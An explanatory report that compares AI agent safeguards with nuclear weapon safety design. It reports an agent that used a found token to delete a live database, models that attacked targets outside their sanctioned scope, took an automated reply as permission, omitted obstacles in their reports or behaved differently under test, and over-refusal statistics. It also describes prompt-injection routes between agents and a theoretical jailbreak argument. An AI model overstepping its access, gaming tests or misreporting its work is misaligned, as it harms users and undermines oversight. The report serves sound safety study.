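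The attacks can still become rarer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier also expects that a researcher will someday find a way to separate the channels, so his "can't" applies to current designs. Meanwhile, he suggests using narrower systems where possible. A traffic camera that can only read number plates will not follow an instruction on a sign to ignore one, but its designer gets this safety by giving up every other capability.

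### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. No attacker was involved. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account soon afterwards in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

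The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice version of a system. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, a kind of digital key, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, and Crane had not known that it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database, which one command deleted in nine seconds, apparently along with its backups.

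The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and calendars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reported that the company had restored all the data. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) adds that the restoration took about an hour and used backups on separate storage.

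The two companies' accounts differ in some details. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular environments or operations. Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens did exist, including some for a single project, but that the token creation process did not make this option obvious. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed the recent backups, whereas Abdelwahab explained that it had made them look unavailable. The companies agree on the central facts that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and that, once it had the token, Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

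When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, and the record of the agent's commands is better evidence. The model produced the answer afterwards, in reply to a question that invited an admission, and a model's account of its own reasons can be as unreliable as its other output.

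The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of a program's code, and the command that deleted the database was not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, although its purpose obviously did. A written rule can fail because the model disregards it or because its author didn't foresee the case, and either could explain this failure.

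The persistence that led to the deletion is often what users want. If a program won't run because a file is missing, a good agent looks for the file instead of stopping. Searching for a missing credential takes the same persistence. An agent that stopped at every obstacle would not have deleted the database, but users would have to do most of its work themselves.

Many commenters under Slashdot's *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database* blamed Crane for letting an agent work near live data without proper backups. Others answered that nobody had given the agent the token. The critics have a point, since a careless contractor who found the same token could have done the same damage. But the incident does show that an instruction in the prompt is not a barrier. Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". One incident can't show how often agents cause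 such damage.

Railway then changed its system so that data deleted by any route can be recovered for 48 hours. The change makes unwanted deletions much less harmful, though no less frequent, and has almost no downside for users who mean to delete something. Weapon designers never had this option, because a detonation can't be undone.

### Cyber skills that nobody asked the model to use

A company may want an agent to attack the company's own network and report the weaknesses. The agent has to be good at breaking into computers, and the same skill works on other people's computers.

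The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its evaluators gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). They were particularly interested in supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. Another AI system simulated the whole environment, so no real computer was at risk. The evaluators also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

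GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because AISI drew on earlier incidents to find situations in which a model might misbehave, and most users have the filters switched on. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. The rates also count only attacks that a model both attempts and has the skill to finish, so some of the increase from one model to the next may come from greater skill. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models.

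The models have become more skilled. AISI later built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI again disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody defended the network during the attacks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the NCSC cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

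Greater skill affects the never requirement even if a model oversteps no more often than before. An attack by a more skilful model is more likely to succeed, which raises the expected harm from an unwanted action in the formula for the best threshold. A developer who keeps the same threshold therefore accepts more expected harm.

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model told users about the work it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI treated unwanted action as serious enough to delay a commercial product, but its stated reasons don't include a rate to compare with AISI's figures.

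### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

The formula for choosing tokens gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential is always positive. Even so, a model won't necessarily produce every possible output eventually. The probability of a particular harmful command might be so small that no model would produce it in billions of years. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens, which reduces some probabilities to exactly zero.

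Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a more substantial argument. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part, P₊, and a badly behaved part, P₋:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The number α is the weight of the bad part, which may be tiny. A prompt can shift the balance. If a sentence is more typical of the bad part than of the good part, then a model that has just read it will continue more like the bad part. In a simplified version of the argument, each such sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^β, so after *n* sentences the odds in favour of the bad part are

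[α / (1 − α)] × e^(βn).

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. The odds become even after about 14 sentences, and after 19 the bad part dominates with a probability above 99 per cent. If better training makes α a thousand times smaller, an attacker needs only seven more sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to a hostile prompt that is long enough.

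The theorem assumes that a model divides into a good part and a bad part, and that the bad part remains distinguishable from the good one sentence after sentence. A real model may not meet these assumptions. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it or that an ordinary user would type it by accident. If the developer limits the length of prompts, a small enough α offers protection. The theorem doesn't cover filters outside the model, which could also block the output. It is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that training alone has made a model safe against attackers, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often the model will misbehave in normal use.

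In normal use, an AI service handles so many requests that even a rate of harmful responses too low to show up in testing can produce a large number of them. A system that gives no harmful responses in a thousand test requests could still have a rate of about three in 1,000, which would mean three million harmful responses over a billion requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a small test. A conventional test records only whether each request produced the bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that it would, even when this was far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few attempts. They then examined how the largest of these probabilities grew as they tried more requests.

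Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of ten million requests will have a one-in-ten chance. The developer can forecast this without having seen a failure. These figures are invented, and the researchers fitted a more careful curve. They found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of undesirable behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

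This is an advantage over weapon testing, where a test in which a switch blocks stray current shows little about how close the switch came to failing. But the forecast assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test. Attackers choose unusual requests on purpose, and a new tool can change what users ask for. A developer can use the method to anticipate rare failures in current use, but it gives much weaker assurance about kinds of requests nobody has sent yet.

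### Demands that are constant and unclear

A warhead may go decades without a request to act, while a popular AI agent receives requests all day, so the best threshold for acting is different. Suppose 99 requests in 100 are legitimate and an unwanted action does 1,000 times as much harm as a refusal. By the earlier formula, the agent should act when the evidence it sees is at least about ten times as likely if the request is legitimate as if it is not. If only one request in a million were legitimate, the required ratio would be about a billion. An agent whose users are mostly honest should therefore act on much weaker evidence than a weapon should.

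Misses are also easy to see in AI agents. A user knows at once when an agent refuses to help, whereas the faulty warheads on Polaris submarines gave no outward sign of trouble. Developers get complaints about refusals every day, but they may hear about an unwanted action only after it has done damage.

The harder problem is that people often don't specify what they want. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space may not have thought about whether that includes deleting last year's photographs. The earlier mathematics assumes that each situation either is a demand or isn't, and that the only difficulty is detecting which. With the photographs, there may be no answer until the user thinks about it, so two people could disagree about whether the same deletion was an error.

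AISI identified a gap in the agents' instructions as a possible contributing cause of a real incident in July 2026. It was testing seven models on simulated networks, in 122 runs, and had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't explain how they could use the rest of the internet. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

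Clearer instructions don't solve the whole problem. In its September simulations, AISI also tried a prompt that limited the exercise to a list of local systems. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

### An agent can ask first

A firing circuit has two choices, to pass current or not. An agent has a third, which is to ask, and this can reduce both errors a great deal. Take the earlier bell-curve example with the two means 3 apart. With two thresholds instead of one, the component can act on strong evidence, decline on weak evidence and ask about everything in between:

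| Rate of each error | Declines below | Acts above | Share of cases in which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.67 | 2.33 | 24% |
| 0.1% | −0.09 | 3.09 | 53% |

The calculation assumes that the person always answers correctly. It doesn't contradict the lower bound on the two errors, because the answer gives the agent evidence it did not have before. Answering takes the person's time, and somebody who has to approve half of an agent's actions may start approving them without reading them.

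Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked before attacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No person was there to answer, and Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking protects against unwanted action only if the agent waits for an answer from someone entitled to give one.

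An AI agent is more like the sentry Harold Agnew met at a German airbase than like a warhead, because it can assess the situation, ask for orders or do nothing. The sentry could also have misjudged the situation, and the coded locks that came later did not depend on his judgement. Developers can likewise build software that supervises an agent, but each added check may slow the agent down.

### Whether training has improved both errors

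Training could make an agent more cautious about everything, which would only raise its threshold for acting. It could also help the agent tell legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. That would be like moving the two bell curves further apart, and the agent could make fewer errors of both kinds.

Some evidence of this emerged in 2026. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports that Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. If the flags were independent, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions,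 in realistic office and browsing tests. Astra is also the more capable model, so it doesn't seem to have become safer just by doing less.

The evidence is limited because OpenAI was testing its own product, and Astra's greater ability on hard tasks doesn't show that it wrongly refuses fewer legitimate requests. At the simulated rate, a million tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, Socket notes that it had more for credential searches, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

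AISI's results seem to show the opposite, since Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI's simulation used everyday programming work, while AISI looked for situations likely to cause trouble. A model may improve on average while getting worse in a few unusual situations, and an average over everyday tasks would hardly show the decline. The average may be the better guide for a coding assistant with limited access, but the unusual situations matter more for a model that can break into computers.

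The next release did not clearly continue the improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had also seen them become easier to talk into complying with high-risk requests, and adjusted their refusals in response.

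GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A weapon switch cannot detect that it is being tested, so engineers can assume that it will respond to the same voltage in the same way in service. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, fewer violations in testing may mean that training has taught it to respect its limits, or only that it has become better at recognising tests.

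## What AI safeguards gain and what they cost

Developers train a model to stay within its limits, and they also surround it with programs that can stop a request, an answer or a command. Each of these safeguards has its own always and never requirements, because it must always stop what is harmful and never stop anything else. If a safeguard misses something harmful, the AI system takes an unwanted action, and if it raises a false alarm, the user is refused a legitimate request, which is called an *over-refusal*.

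Judging a safeguard requires knowing both the share of attacks it stops and the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Anthropic has published both figures for two kinds of safeguard, one for dangerous questions and one for a coding agent's commands.

### Filters for dangerous questions

Constitutional Classifiers are filters Anthropic made that are meant to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The developers write a "constitution", a list of topics to block (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and topics to allow (such as school chemistry). A language model turns the list into example conversations, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the estimated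 chance of harm passes a threshold.

The first version was heavily weighted towards catching harm. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found one. But this version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

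For the next version, the developers roughly followed the Neyman–Pearson lemma in setting their thresholds. They fixed limits on over-refusal, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The filters could raise the refusal rate by no more than five percentage points on OR-Bench, a public benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and by no more than half a point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

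In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported results for filters that covered only chemical weapons. With the filters, the model blocked 95 per cent of attacks that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14 per cent without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

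Over-refusal rates vary widely between users. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, which contains much harder science questions. A professional chemist would therefore get far more over-refusals than most people.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic published a year later. Its filter evaluates each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless by itself. A first check runs on every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway, so it adds almost no compute.

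Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems. They counted a flaw as serious if one method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| System | Serious flaws | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
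| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system refused 0.05 per cent of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073 per cent the table gives for the last-generation system. This is a fairer comparison than the researchers' contrast with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold.

These rates presumably also include correct refusals of harmful requests, so the final filter's over-refusals came to at most 0.05 per cent of traffic. That figure excludes any legitimate requests that the model itself declined.

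### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

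Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people approve by habit. Real users may be more careful, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose agent can reach a live database.

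Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single permissions. People may pay more attention to requests that are rarer and cover more, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier. Claude Code still allows some actions without a check, such as reading files and editing them inside the project folder. The classifier checks every other action in a quick first stage, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that stage rejects an action, the classifier reviews it again with written reasoning, and Claude Code blocks the action only if the second stage also rejects it.

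Anthropic's 2026 figures show what the second stage does:

| Test set | Error | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Attempt allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

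False alarms fall to about a twentieth and misses roughly triple, as expected when two components have to agree. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent figure "the honest number". It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes, for example, may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the uncertainty is about what the user meant.

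The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for approval. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. Restoring this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest cases of overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

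Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 500 checked commands would have two false alarms on average, which would be a serious nuisance if each one stopped the work.

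In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had rejected. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

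### The same tradeoff or a better one

Some of these changes only exchange one error for the other. The second stage of auto mode explicitly makes this trade, and the last step in developing the weapons filters may have made it too. Adding the probe raised refusals from 0.036 to 0.050 per cent of traffic, while the rate of serious flaws fell from about nine to five per million attempts. But the lower rate is based on a single flaw, which is too few to establish that the fall was real. The clear benefit of that step was that it cut cost to an eighth.

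The earlier steps look better, because the two-stage system had roughly half the last generation's rate of both errors. Even here, the counts of flaws are small. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious flaws on average, but would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. With much effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found methods that worked generally against the two-stage system, so a count of flaws depends on the attackers as well as the filter.

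Stronger evidence comes from experiments that hold one type of error fixed and measure the other. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same rate of false alarms, classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data. When the share of attacks caught was held constant, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer innocent chemistry questions. These gains came from distinguishing attacks from innocent questions more accurately rather than from changing the threshold for flagging them.

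They also found that the list of permitted topics improved attack detection by more than 40 per cent. Without examples of harmless chemistry, a classifier has trouble telling it from dangerous chemistry, so the developer has to raise the threshold for blocking to avoid refusing too many harmless requests.

A classifier can also improve by using different evidence. The probe reads the guarded model's internal numbers instead of its text, which is closer to adding a temperature sensor than a second pressure sensor on the same pipe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier caught more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all three had learned from similar data.

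Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. The miss rate on such attacks then fell from 12 to 7 per cent, but the August announcement gives no new false-alarm rate. Without one, it is unclear whether the classifier became better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones or simply blocks more actions.

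The announcement also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The company did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the people and tasks in each group may have differed.

A test's appearance can also change the over-refusal rate. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark designed around attacks, perhaps because it associated the setting with misuse. The figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that the model completed 69 per cent of the tasks without added protection, which is impossible if it refused more than half of them in the same runs. If the setting did cause refusals,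 such benchmarks may overstate how often a cautious model refuses in ordinary work.

### Keeping dangerous actions out of reach

All these safeguards depend on a model's judgement, and one model may repeat another's mistakes. Developers can also limit what an agent is able to do, regardless of what any model concludes. Sandia's three principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability are a convenient way to sort these limits. The analogy is this report's own and does not imply that AI developers learned from weapon designers.

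A sandbox is a form of isolation that runs the agent in a closed environment containing only what the task needs. An agent without a connection to the live database can't delete it. Narrow permissions work the same way. The token the agent found at PocketOS would have done no harm if it had let the agent manage only web addresses. Railway's 48-hour recovery period is a looser version, since it blocks only permanent deletion.

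Isolation also makes an agent less useful. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An opening in the barrier brings back some of the risk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits e-mail, confidential data can leak out in a plausible message. A sandbox that allows all e-mail has no equivalent of the strong link that covers the opening in a nuclear weapon's barrier.

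A safeguard also protects only against the actions it covers. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on an independent test of auto mode in 128 situations where it was unclear what the agent had permission to do. The miss rate was 81 per cent, which isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent because the test concentrated on ambiguous cases. The rate was high partly because many risky changes were made through file edits that never reached the classifier. Anthropic lets edits inside the project through because users can review them in the version history. But if one of those files controls a live server, restoring it later won't undo what the server did in the meantime.

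People also remove barriers that slow them down. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a permission prompt, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Air force crews similarly set the locks on alert bombers' weapons to zero.

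Anthropic responded partly by reducing the temptation. Auto mode interrupts users less and ignores their broadest rules while it is on. But the company still recommended isolated environments when it first offered the mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

### Approval that a model cannot imitate

Incompatibility means using a signal that nothing else will produce by accident. For an agent, this could be a button in a separate window that the user has to press before a command runs. Neither the model nor an attacker's text in a web page can press it. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack. If the software had required a button press, no reply in the conversation could have let the command run.

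The button guarantees that a person approved the command, but not that the person understood it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved a dangerous command through a genuine approval channel. Similarly, a weapon's unique signal shows that somebody meant to send it, but not that the decision was right.

With vetted access, the developer uses information from outside the conversation to decide who may use a dangerous capability. A security engineer and a criminal might ask for help in the same words, but if the developer has already checked the user's identity and employer, the system has evidence that isn't in the text.

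In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a model's full cybersecurity features, and ten of them intend harm. If vetting admits 90 per cent of the honest applicants and 10 per cent of the others, 891 honest users and one dishonest user get access. The share of dishonest users falls from one in 100 to one in 892, but 99 honest applicants don't get access. Vetting also fails if somebody steals an approved account. Despite these limits, it lets the developer relax the filter for approved users while keeping it strict for everyone else.

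### Knowledge left out of training

None of these safeguards helps much once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the filters around it and retrain it to answer dangerous questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

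The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they discarded every document containing at least two keywords, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

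The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, but the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. Retraining on unrelated text didn't give them the knowledge either.

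But the filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might find and use what its developers had left out of its training data. The researchers reply that anyone who can find the passage with such a tool could also find it without the model. They tested knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions, which don't measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

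They also tried circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic after training. It stopped models from using the supplied passages, but retraining on ordinary text quickly undid it. Circuit breaking and filtering together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

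Leaving knowledge out of a model resembles inoperability, because the model lacks something required for the harmful action. But a weak link fails only in an accident, whereas a filtered model always lacks the knowledge, even when a vaccine researcher asks for it.

The early bombs with a removable capsule are a closer match. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could store sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The model would get that material when a trusted user needed it, much as a bomb got its capsule.

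Removing knowledge from a model works best when a developer can separate that knowledge from the rest. A model that can find and repair faults in software already has much of the skill needed to exploit them, so removing that skill would probably make it a worse programmer. Sharma and colleagues point out that this method is also less flexible than classifiers, which developers can update when a new threat appears.

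### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. It divides the work between two models so that the one that plans the actions never receives the untrusted text, instead of teaching a model to tell instructions from data.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the notes from Monday's meeting and send the summary to Anna. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

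1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and e-mails the result to Anna.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
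4. Before the e-mail goes out, the interpreter checks where its contents came from and whether the security policy allows Anna to receive them.

If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to a stranger, it may cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary. But that model can't send anything, and the program's only e-mail step is addressed to Anna.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of tool calls the agent could make. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch. For this kind of attack, CaMeL makes the third premise of the original argument false, because text in a document can no longer trigger an action outside the plan.

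The guarantee limits which tasks the system can do, because the planning model has to write the whole program before the notes are read. If a user says, "Do what my manager asks in her last message," the model can't plan the task, because the necessary steps are in a message it isn't allowed to see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as a fundamental limitation of the approach.

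Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that a coordinating agent shared out among four specialist agents. When CaMeL protected each agent, the five models' task completion rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, reports that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable on the AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters and defensive prompts in the tests in *ToolFence* (2026).

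To measure the benefit, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each model in a version of AgentDojo that they had adapted for teams of agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
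| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL prevents more than a third of the attacks on GPT-4.1 from succeeding. It has no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test, because that model already resisted every attack. A developer who looked only at these figures would not accept fewer completed tasks to protect GPT-5.5.

The case for using CaMeL with a strong model is that its guarantee about the plan also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, while the measured rate applies only to the fixed set of attacks in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that a large study in which attackers could adapt found some successful attacks against every leading model it tested. A company might reasonably accept a 13-point loss for an agent that can make payments, but not for one that only sorts photographs.

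The burden is much greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They normally look at the screen before each click, but a planning model that cannot see untrusted content has to prepare for every likely screen in advance. Foerster and colleagues developed a version that writes long plans with many alternatives. These plans average about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan goes unused in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

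It also left a gap, because misleading content on the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch of an approved plan. CaMeL's original design limits this kind of damage with security policies, such as a restriction on who can receive an e-mail. Useful policies are much harder to write for clicks, because a click on a given point of the screen could mean anything, while "send an e-mail" has a clear meaning. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence here to be probabilistic, so it would again need a threshold, with the two kinds of error that involves.

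The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One agent correctly treated text from a database as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then included that text in a message to the third. The third agent treated the message as a trusted instruction from its user, so it planned an extra e-mail that sent private data to an outsider. In the larger test with CaMeL on each agent, every attack that still succeeded crossed a boundary between agents in this way.

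The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the interpreter enforcing the separation. None of the 949 attacks on each model then succeeded. Performance on the industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The agents can still pass on false information, because the guarantee covers which actions they take, not whether the text they read is true.
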